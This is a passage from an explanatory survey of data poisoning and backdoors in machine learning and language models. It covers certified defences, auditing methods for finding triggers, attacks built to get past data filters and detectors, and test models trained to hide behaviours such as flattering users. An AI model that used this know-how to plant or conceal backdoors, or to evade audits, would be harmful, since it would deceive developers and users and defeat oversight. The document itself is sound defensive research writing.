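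The best results came from combining the run-off with more training. Rezaei and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 50 parts and trained 32 networks on each, averaging their scores before the vote. The vote was right and certified against 18 changes on 51.8% of test pictures, compared with 26.6% for the overlapping method with the same amount of training. That is twice as many changes as in Levine and Feizi's result, but the method needs 1,600 networks, and 18 changes are only 0.036% of the sample. The run-off alone needs no extra training. With 250 parts, training took about 3 hours on one graphics card, while the overlapping method in one of its settings took 47.3 hours.

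Partition and vote may have little room for improvement in the general case. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this defence is within a constant factor of the best possible one, if the paper's conjecture is true and the base models learn as much as possible from their data.

Part of the difficulty is the assumption that one bad example is enough to give an attacker control of a whole model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops this assumption for changed labels by calculating how many each model can withstand. With this calculation and robust models, splitting the training data into a few large parts gave stronger certificates than splitting it into a very large number of small ones. The exact calculation applies to very wide networks, and the paper leaves effective versions for networks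 of ordinary width to future work.

### Certificates for language models

A language model chooses one token at a time from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and each choice affects the ones that follow. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts partition and vote to this setting. It distinguishes stability, where an attacker cannot change the output at all, from validity, where an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output.

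It is often easier to certify validity, meaning that an attacker cannot force a harmful output, than to certify that the attacker cannot change the output at all. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 60 votes for A, 30 for B and 10 for a harmful token H. An attacker can change the output by switching 16 votes from A to B. To make H win, the attacker must switch 26 votes from A to H, which leaves H with 36, A with 34 and B with 30.

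In the main experiment, Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 examples of requests that an assistant should answer by calling a software tool. They divided these into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about 1 billion parameters on each part. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the set, to make the models' vote choose a different valid tool call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. That comparison doesn't show how accurate a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples would have been.

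This protection makes users wait longer for answers. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics card instead of 0.3, because the card had to run 500 models in turn. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but lowered the accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Certificates for longer text are weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also trained 20 models on parts of a dataset of human preferences between answers. With the run-off election, they certified an average of about eight tokens against one change, but only about one token against nine changes.

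They then poisoned 10% of the preference data itself, which is far more than any of these certificates covers. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time. The vote reduced this to 5.7%, and the success rate fell in all 24 comparisons. Most or all of the 20 parts must have contained poison, so the proof cannot explain the improvement. Voting can therefore help in practice well beyond its proven guarantee, perhaps because each part held too few poisoned examples for its model to learn the behaviour properly.

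None of this protects pretraining. All 500 models in the main experiment started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could have affected every vote. Partitioning the pretraining text itself would greatly reduce accuracy. To certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need a lead of at least 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models. If the corpus contained 500 billion tokens, each model would learn from at most 1 billion tokens.

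### Differential privacy

Partition and vote limits how many models an example can affect, while differential privacy limits how much an example can change a single model. Researchers developed differential privacy so that nobody could tell from a model or a published statistic whether a particular person's record was in the data, but the same limit applies to a poisoned record.

A randomised training method M has pure differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two samples D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

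P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here ε measures the strength of the guarantee, not the share of poisoned records, and a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. If an attacker poisons k records, the bound applies k times in succession, so the probability of any outcome, such as the filter letting a given message through, can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε).

With ε = 1, one poisoned record can multiply the probability that the filter lets the message through by at most 2.7. For five records the factor is e⁵, or about 148. If an honestly trained filter had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting the message through, five poisoned records could raise it to about 1.5%. With ten records the factor is about 22,000 and the bound exceeds 100%, so differential privacy no longer guarantees that the attack will fail, although it still may.

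A smaller ε keeps the guarantee useful against more poisoned records. With ε = 0.01, even 250 of them give a factor of only about 12. The usual method for neural networks caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total before each update. The cap stops a poisoned message from having 99 times the influence of an honest one, and the noise masks the influence that remains. A smaller ε needs more noise, which reduces accuracy because it also masks what the model should have learned from honest examples. This method generally provides only approximate differential privacy, which allows a small extra probability of failure that also grows with k.

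Vassilev and colleagues include differential privacy among the defences against targeted poisoning, but warn that it may reduce accuracy and that developers need to weigh this for each application. They say that in federated training, clipping and differential privacy can reduce the harm to some extent but do not remove it. The guarantee is useful against a handful of poisoned records, but covering hundreds requires an ε so small that few projects could accept the loss of accuracy.

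### The rest of the French list

Vallet lists many other measures for strengthening the training process, but only some of them have a known connection with poisoning. He introduces data augmentation, randomisation and adversarial training as protection against corrupted inputs to a finished system, but says a few lines later that they primarily aim to prevent poisoning.

Data augmentation adds slightly changed copies of training examples, such as cropped or mirrored pictures. It could plausibly weaken an attack like *Poison Frogs*, whose tiny pixel changes have to produce exact features, but mirroring a picture of a stop sign with a yellow sticker doesn't remove the sticker. Rezaei and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Borgnia and colleagues claim that strong augmentation counters both poisoning and backdoors without reducing accuracy, but also list augmentation among the defences that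 tend to break once an attacker adapts to them. Augmentation can help partition and vote by making the models more accurate, so that they agree more often and give larger certificates.

Adding random noise to training examples has led to proofs that limited poisoning cannot change a model's prediction, but these proofs cover only small changes to the pictures themselves. Levine and Feizi describe one method that could certify binary MNIST only against changes equivalent to about two pixels across all 13,007 training pictures. Noise in the labels works better. One method, which in effect flips training labels at random many times and takes the consensus, could certify half of CIFAR-10's test pictures against 175 changed labels. Adding noise only once provides neither proof.

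Adversarial training teaches a model to classify inputs correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly. The variant that Vallet calls ensemble adversarial training, which borrows altered examples from other models, has the same purpose. Li and colleagues treat adversarial training as a defence against attacks on finished models and do not mention it in their summary of poisoning defences. It might also weaken poison that relies on tiny pixel changes. A backdoor with an obvious trigger is a different problem, because the model has learned from its training sample that the trigger is good evidence for a class.

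Most of his conventional measures serve other ends:

- Cross-validation trains on most of the sample, tests on the rest, and rotates the parts. It estimates how reliable a model is without changing how it learns.
- Batch normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between a network's layers, which makes training faster and more stable.
- Quantisation stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory and computation.
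- Dropout switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting. It can even become a target, since Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which someone who controls this randomness lowers the accuracy on chosen classes.
- Defensive distillation trains a second, smoother model on the outputs of the first, to make it harder to exploit weaknesses with altered inputs.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend none of these five in their sections on mitigating poisoning. The five might still have some effect. For instance, dropout and other limits on overfitting might make a model slower to memorise a few odd examples. But a developer has no good reason to count them as protection without testing them on poisoned data.

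Pruning is a partial exception. Vallet recommends removing unneeded connections to make a network smaller and faster, but Vassilev and colleagues also list it as a way to repair a model found to have a backdoor. A backdoor may depend on neurons that ordinary inputs hardly use, and pruning for speed alone could leave those neurons in place.

The measures on the list that combine several models have a better claim to be defences against poisoning. Researchers proposed bagging, which trains each model on a random selection of examples, as such a defence in 2011, and later work derived certificates for it. These certificates hold only with high probability, because the selections are random and one example can end up in several models. Micromodels, from 2008, are an early method related to partition and vote. The method trains models on subsets of network traffic and uses their majority vote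 to clean the sample. PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, trains a final model on the noisy votes of many others. Each of those learns from a separate part of the data, so PATE should also limit the effect of one poisoned example, but Vallet presents it as protection for confidentiality and gives no test against poisoning.

### Retraining cheaply with SISA

If the poison gets past all of these methods, the developer has to remove it and train again. The developer can do this with SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated), a technique Vallet mentions for deleting a person's data from a model when they exercise their legal right to object.

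The developer divides the sample into separate parts, called shards, and trains an isolated model on each. The training program adds each shard's examples in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. The system combines the models' outputs to give an answer. Suppose there are 20 equal shards and the developer finds one poisoned message in the eighth slice of one of them. The other 19 models were not trained on it. The developer loads the copy saved before the eighth slice, deletes the message and resumes training, which takes less than 5% of the computation of the original training.

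This assumes that someone has found the poisoned examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack on the finished model back to the training examples that caused it.

SISA and partition-and-vote divide the sample in the same way, so a developer who adopts one gets much of the benefit of the other. Both lose accuracy because they train each model on less data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) brings certificates for poisoning, unlearning and differential privacy into one framework. The three belong together because each depends on how much a model would change if a few of its training examples were different.

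The savings shrink quickly if the poison is spread out. Ten poisoned messages placed at random in 20 shards will affect about eight of them on average, and 50 will affect 18 or 19. A developer can limit the spread by putting all the examples from one source into the same shard. If that source carries out an attack, only one model needs retraining, and until the poison is detected it can change only one vote, however many examples the source supplied. An attacker would need many sources to win the vote, so this protection depends on an accurate record of who supplied each example.

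## The case for putting the effort elsewhere: model audits and ordinary security

A company that downloads a trained model has no record of who supplied the training examples and no control over how the model was trained. Many organisations are in this position, so the US intelligence research agency IARPA began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to look for backdoors in trained models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that no single organisation can fully vet the outside datasets and models it relies on.

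People who favour audits think the effort should go into examining the finished model. Other sceptics think that poisoning is an unlikely attack, and that unprotected backups and flawed software deserve more attention.

### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of its training examples, though, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user. If a user asks the trained model for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, it answers Lima, unless the question begins with the phrase, in which case it answers Quito.

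An ordinary test misses such a backdoor, as it did in the toy spam filter, because accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88% while the trigger works almost every time. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports a similar result for larger models, which lost less than 1% on a standard chatbot test although their triggers worked in over 94% of attempts.

Guessing the trigger is hardly practical. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are about 119 trillion possible phrases of just three tokens.

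### Reconstructing the trigger

Auditors can instead try to work backwards from the model to the trigger. The historical reference is Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each class t, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network put almost any picture in that class. The search minimises

average of ℓ(f((1 − m) × x + m × Δ), t) + λ × |m|

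Here x is a clean picture, f is the network and Δ is the content of the patch. The mask m sets how much of each pixel the patch covers, |m| is the total area covered, and λ controls the preference for small patches.

Making a network read every sign as a speed limit normally takes a large patch, but if the network has a backdoor, a patch about the size of the attacker's sticker may be enough. Suppose nine of a network's ten classes need patches of 82 to 120 pixels, and the tenth needs only 9. The median size is 100 pixels, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse divides each class's distance from the median by 1.48 times the median distance, so the tenth class scores 91/14.8, or about 6. Neural Cleanse treats a score above 2 as suspicious.

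Li and colleagues note that defences of this type need full access to the model and a small set of clean examples. A small patch also does not prove an attack, since Reese and colleagues found that shortcuts learned in ordinary training can have the same effect.

The search is manageable for ten classes but not for a language model, whose vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, and they use this to avoid most of the search. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 settings for choosing words. Some of the outputs reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the strings that recur most often and cuts them into candidate triggers.

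The scanner puts each candidate trigger in front of ordinary questions and measures three effects. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the question, make its output more predictable, and make its usual answer less likely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the strongest effects and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be exact. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

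Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when a trigger appeared. It found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The scanner detected 83% of backdoored models with 8 billion parameters, compared with 77% for another scanner, BAIT, and 42% for a third, ICLScan, which works only if the planted behaviour is known in advance.

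Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Even a 1% rate would matter in a large public collection. If one of 1,000 models had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about ten clean models and probably the bad one. The scanner does at least produce a candidate trigger that a person can test.

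Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the company's own scanner as only one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's servers. It works best on backdoors with a fixed response. It also depends on memorisation, which is not always strong. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had planted.

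### Reading activations and weights

Activations are the numbers that a network calculates at each layer as it processes an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them to separate prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. But the researchers knew the triggers, which an auditor usually doesn't.

Haselhorst and colleagues designed a method that needs no such knowledge. They take a trusted model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor, because the trigger is almost certainly absent from those prompts. The auditor then runs both models on other prompts and gives each prompt x the score

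s(x) = Σⱼ ‖aⱼ(x) − bⱼ(x)‖

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the two models' activations at layer j. A high score means that the suspect does something the imitation never learned.

One suspect model produced Voldemort quotes whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Such prompts scored 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar but harmless prompts scored only 3 above. The difference was much smaller (4.8 against 3.0) for a backdoor that was triggered only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy.

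In a real audit, the auditor does not have the trigger prompts, so they read the highest-scoring prompts in a general collection and look for a pattern. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts and measured how near the top the relevant groups came, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. Results for eight backdoors ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. They deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. The ranking also gives no false-alarm rate, since some prompt will score highest even in a clean model.

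Khilar's method examines the model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the trusted original's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each token's result with the same measurement on several clean fine-tuned models, because all fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a separate detection test, it flagged two of six clean models at first and none after a correction for differences in how the models were trained.

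But these models were small, and Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large ones. Khilar also trained a model to keep the telltale measurement low, and the method found no triggers in it, although the backdoor still worked every time.

Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that someone who sets a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison the data. According to one recent argument, a backdoor simple enough for a model to learn from examples is also simple enough for an auditor to reconstruct.

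### Questioning the model automatically

An auditor can also have another language model question the suspect model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 56 versions of a model with 70 billion parameters. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. The investigating model chatted with each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

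Audits succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by generating many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. The average success rate across all tools was only 22.2% for the model versions that were hardest to audit. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best questioning tools. One that pushed the audited model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads.

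One of the behaviours resembled a backdoor, because the model gave uncritical praise only to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered it. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. A nonsense trigger would probably be harder to find than most of these behaviours, several of which appear in normal conversation.

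The ten guesses also mean that these success rates don't measure false alarms. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) measures them for a method that feeds a model's output back to it as the next input. The method found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the auditor repeated the same prompt. On clean models, it raised false alarms in 0.17% of rounds, while repeating the prompt raised none. If rounds were independent and equally likely to succeed, 100 rounds would find a trigger about 89% of the time but would also raise at least one false alarm on about 15% of clean models.

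### Ordinary security first

In its January 2026 guidance, CNIL writes that the most likely risks today lie in components other than the model, such as backups, interfaces and communications. An attacker may find it easier to obtain training data through a software flaw than by membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. CNIL doesn't make the same comparison for poisoning, and it gives no figures to support its ranking.

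The argument carries over in part. An intruder who can read an unprotected training server may also be able to alter the sample or replace the finished model, so a developer who fears poisoning has to fix the server anyway. Some attacks on AI systems don't involve learning. Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide malware in a model file so that it runs when somebody loads the file. CNIL recommends storing models in safer formats such as safetensors instead of formats like pickle, which make it easy to inject code.

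Sceptics can also point out that published attacks are often much less effective under realistic conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) cite a survey in which 28 organisations feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. They recreated four attacks on image classifiers. Under their original conditions, the attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of attempts.

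Small changes greatly affected how often the attacks succeeded. Data augmentation, which is standard practice, reduced the success rate of *Poison Frogs* from 92% to 51% and that of Zhu's later attack from 88% to 19%. When the target photograph was mirrored, *Poison Frogs* succeeded only 7% of the time. Success also varied with dataset size, even when the poison share stayed at 1%. Some poisoned pictures were so distorted that a person would have noticed.

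The team then tested six attacks under the same conditions. They poisoned 1% of the training images, limited how far each pixel could change, and chose the targets at random. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack success (%) | Original conditions | Fine-tuning, network known to attacker | Fine-tuning, network unknown | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poison Frogs* | 92 | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
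| Zhu's attack | 88 | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26.0 |

The four older attacks almost always failed against a network trained from scratch. But Witches' Brew, one of the newest, succeeded in about a quarter of attempts, and Bullseye Polytope reached 44% on a second dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many methods pose no practical threat but that some recent ones should worry practitioners. They tested only subtle changes to images, so their results are weak evidence about language models, where an attacker can write any text they like.

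### Access to the data, and who moves first

When Anthropic announced the experiment that used 250 documents to plant a backdoor, in October 2025, it argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, not producing enough documents. It said that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Some training samples are harder to poison than others. Carlini and colleagues studied public image datasets that an attacker could poison cheaply by buying lapsed web addresses. Poisoning a private fine-tuning set usually takes a break-in or an insider, and ordinary security is the main protection against both.

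Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. An attacker who wrote a web page in 2024 couldn't have designed it to evade a detector invented in 2026. The attacker must also plan for post-training that may weaken the backdoor. Anthropic used this argument to justify publishing a result that might encourage attackers. It cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

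The defender has this advantage only if somebody does the inspection, and it shrinks if the attacker can predict the method. Khilar's successful attack used such a prediction, but it also required control of the training objective, which someone who only publishes web pages doesn't have. So the advantage is probably greater against outsiders than against a dishonest supplier of finished models.

### Late audits and hidden attacks

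People who favour checking the data reply that an audit comes after the developer has paid for training. Repairing the model may not avoid a second training run. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because repairs can reduce the threat but nobody can be sure that the model is clean afterwards. A developer could limit the loss by scanning saved copies during training, and could search the sample for a reconstructed trigger to help find the poisoned examples. The objection hardly matters to a company choosing among free models, which can reject one and download another.

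The small number of known poisoning attacks may not justify giving ordinary breaches priority, because attackers design backdoors to stay hidden and a victim whose model passes its usual tests has no reason to look for one. If attackers had planted 20 backdoors in widely used models, and each had a 5% chance of discovery, there would be a 36% chance that nobody had found any of them. The lack of known cases doesn't show that hidden attacks are common either, since nobody would have found any if none existed. Auditors could get better evidence by scanning large public collections of models, although they would learn only about the kinds of backdoor their scanners can detect.

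## Whether inspecting the data can find poison

Scanning finished models would matter less if developers could find the poison before training. The three views disagree first about whether developers can. A textbook from eCampusOntario gives the reasoning for guarding the data, which is that poisoned examples must differ from the rest of the sample to influence the model, so a filter can find and remove them. If that is right, a good filter should stop even an attacker who knows how it works. People who would protect the learning method predict that such an attacker will choose examples that pass the filter, so its success against older attacks would be weak evidence that it will stop the next one. People who favour audits expect some poison to be easier to recognise in the model's behaviour than in the examples.

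### Filters against an attacker who expects them

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang put the data side's prediction to a hard test in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), which they published in a journal in 2022. They designed attacks to get past five common filters at once. Each filter scores examples by a different measure of how unusual they are:

- the distance from the average of the example's class
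- the same distance, but only along the line between the averages of the two classes
- the example's loss under a model trained on the whole suspect sample
- how far the example lies outside the main directions in which the sample varies
- the distance to the fifth-nearest example.

The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean sample. The defender scored the mixed sample, removed the most unusual 5% of each class, and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

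The filters stopped every earlier attack the team tried, but the new attacks got through. On the Enron spam emails, the classifier's error rose from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, which the classifier sorted into positive and negative, it rose from 12% to 29%. The fastest attack took only 27 seconds to prepare poison that raised the Enron error to 17%.

Distance from the average is a poor test for poison partly because ordinary examples are often far from the average too. Suppose a filter describes each message by 1,000 independent numbers, and in honest mail each number varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A typical honest message is then about √1,000, or 32, from the average, because small deviations in many numbers add up. A test that measures only distance would therefore not flag poisoned messages at a distance of 32.

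Honest messages lie in all directions from the average, so their deviations mostly cancel out, but poisoned messages can all lie in the same direction. With 1,000 numbers per message, an ordinary distance from the average is about 32. If the attacker adds 3% more messages at that distance, they move the average by 0.03/1.03 × 32, or about 0.9, which is almost one standard deviation. With only one number per message, poison at an ordinary distance of 1 would move the average by only 0.03. Koh and colleagues suspect that the Enron and IMDB classifiers were easier to attack partly because their data has so many dimensions.

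Comparing each example with its neighbours doesn't solve the problem. If six poisoned messages are nearly identical, each has five close neighbours and seems to belong to an ordinary group. The textbook's reasoning has a gap because poisoned examples must differ from honest ones as a group to change the model, but none has to look unusual on its own.

Checking the whole group together can do better. In the example with 1,000 numbers, the variance in the poisoned direction would rise from 1 to about 29, and the spectral signatures method would detect the poison. SEVER also did better on the Enron emails, but against different attacks, so the two results are not directly comparable. Koh and colleagues call SEVER promising and suggest designing an attack against it.

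They also gave their attacker a lot of help. The attacker knew the clean training sample, the test set and the learning procedure. Without the test set, the strongest attack reached an error of 19.0% instead of 23.7%. When the defender trained the classifier differently from how the attacker had assumed, the filter based on loss prevented much of the damage. The attacker also controlled the content and labels of the poisoned examples. When the team only relabelled genuine examples, the attack was much weaker, so the result is less worrying for a company whose contractors can change labels but not messages.

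Some data is also easier to protect. The attacks did less damage on two simpler tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and telling dogs from fish. Earlier work had proved that two of the distance filters limit the damage on these tasks, but could not prove this for Enron or IMDB. All the classifiers were linear, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether their attacks would work on neural networks.

Defenders can also use information that isn't in the examples themselves. An early filter used each example's arrival time, on the assumption that an attack is confined to a short period. Other defences, such as RONI, compare new examples with a trusted set. But Koh and colleagues point out that a team that could check a very large trusted set could train on it and ignore everything else. They consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without rejecting honest examples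 that are unlike it.

### Subliminal learning

Koh and colleagues' poison was related to the task, since spam filters learn from words and the attacker chose the words. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that data can pass on a behaviour to which it has no visible connection. They had a language model with some trait, such as a liking for owls, produce sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the first model's (the teacher's) numbers, it came to prefer owls too.

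A person who checked the sample would find only numbers. The trait could also be harmful. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, students of a badly behaved teacher produced harmful answers even though the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

Cloud and colleagues report that the effect occurs only when the teacher and the student share the same base model, and so start from the same weights. One hypothesis is that the links between outputs depend on the weights. In one set of weights, for example, anything that makes the number 87 more likely might also make the word "owl" slightly more likely. A teacher that favours owls would then write 87 a little too often, and training a student with the same weights to do the same would also make "owl" more likely. In a model with other weights, 87 might be linked to a different word or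 to none. Nature Asia reports that the mechanism remains unclear, and that the team considers the traits it tested simplistic.

Later work found the effect fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in open models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This common method leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains only a small addition to them:

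W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, r is the width they share (the rank), and α sets the size of the addition. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

The team fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about its favourite animal. Afterwards, it did so in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32, and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank with the strongest effect differed between animals, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when the team fine-tuned all the weights.

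The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Without the system prompt used in its training, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers. Most of the effect came from what the model computed at words that appeared in both training and testing, such as its own name.

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper may be slightly too strong. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes these models, so their own conclusion covers only the open models they tested.

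A remedy may also exist. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect disappeared when the training error excluded tokens on which the teacher and the student made different predictions. Finding these tokens requires access to the teacher, which a developer has for text from their own models but not for text from a stranger.

Subliminal learning is strong evidence that harmless-looking data can be harmful, but it would be an unreliable way to attack a model. The developers most at risk are probably those who generate training data with a copy of the model they are about to train. For them, a record of which model generated the data is more useful than any filter on the text.

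In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report poison that survived all eleven data-level defences they tested, including one that paraphrased every sample, although poisoned examples usually made up the whole fine-tuning set.

### Rewriting instead of removing

Rewriting every training example, unlike filtering, doesn't require identifying the poisoned ones. If a trigger is an odd phrase, the rewritten version may omit it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested this idea on fine-tuning data for language models.

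For each training example, their program finds the three most similar examples in a collection of harmless text. It gives these to a language model with 8 billion parameters to show what a safe version might look like, and instructs the model to rephrase the original without any malicious intent. The developer then fine-tunes on the rewritten sample.

The team used five backdoor attacks to try to make models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. The attacks had visible triggers, such as the invented word "BadMagic" or the phrase "Current year: 2024". Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each poisoned sample and compared rewriting with other defences. The table gives some of their results. The times are for one attack on the largest model and include fine-tuning and testing.

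| Defence | Average attack success rate (%) | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 4.68 |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7 | 6.48 |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2 | 5.34 |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0 | 6.43 |
| CleanGen (checks each answer as the model writes it) | 49.0 | 33.67 |
| CROW (changes the fine-tuning method) | 68.6 | 9.15 |

Rewriting with harmless examples had the lowest average and took 38.5% longer than no defence. Its results ranged from 16.5% to 44.6% across models. On the model where it did best, CleanGen did slightly better, at 14.7%.

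The remaining 30.7% may overstate how much of the backdoors survived. Halloran and Bhatt counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to refuse, and in a separate test, two of the four models complied with 20% to 27% of harmful requests before any poisoning.

That separate test used poison without a trigger. In a sample of 5,000 examples, 2% taught the model to comply with harmful requests in general. Training on this sample raised the share of such requests that one model with 8 billion parameters complied with from 2.1% to 72.0%. Rewriting with harmless examples reduced the figure to 33.4%, while plain paraphrasing left it at 73.3% because it preserved the harmful meaning of the poisoned examples.

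Rewriting did not noticeably damage ordinary fine-tuning data. When the team rewrote a clean sample of instructions and answers, the four models' average scores on seven standard tests stayed the same or rose by up to 2.4%. But those tests might not reveal the loss of an unusual fact or style, and the rewriter stopped after 256 tokens, which would truncate long documents.

Each sample in the backdoor tests had only 800 examples, half of them poisoned. A real attacker would usually control a much smaller share, and a few surviving poisoned examples in a large sample could have a different effect. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the same rewriter is more likely to produce a benign rewrite with harmless examples than without them. The proof doesn't establish how likely a benign rewrite is, so it is much weaker than a certificate.

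Most importantly, none of the attackers knew that the developer would rewrite the data. The filters in Koh and colleagues' experiments also did well until somebody designed an attack against them. Rewriting is a promising defence against overt triggers in small fine-tuning sets, but there is little reason to trust it against an attacker who expects it. The rewriting model also influences every training example, so a developer would need to know where that model came from.

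### How good a filter has to be

A filter doesn't have to catch everything. Suppose a corpus of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the clean text. It leaves two or three poisoned documents in the corpus and discards about 100,000 clean ones. Losing 1% of the clean text usually does little harm, and two or three documents are far too few to install the kind of backdoor in the 250-document experiment, where 100 documents failed. Against that attack, a filter that caught only 60% of the poison would have left 100 documents, the same number that failed.

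Discarding the flagged documents is much less work than reading them. Only about one in 400 is poisoned, and a person spending 30 seconds on each would need more than 800 hours to check them all.

The attacker can respond by planting more. If c is the share of poison that the filter catches, the attacker needs

250 / (1 − c)

documents to have 250 left. That is 25,000 documents against a filter that catches 99%. For someone who has to buy web addresses or break into sites, a hundredfold increase may be prohibitive. Someone who can generate pages automatically on a site of their own may hardly notice it, unless the developer caps the contribution of each source.

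This calculation assumes that the filter can detect the poison. If the poison looks like clean text, the filter flags it at the same 1% rate, which removes two or three of the 250 poisoned documents and leaves the attack almost intact. A developer can't distinguish the two cases by the number of flagged documents, since it is about 100,000 in both.

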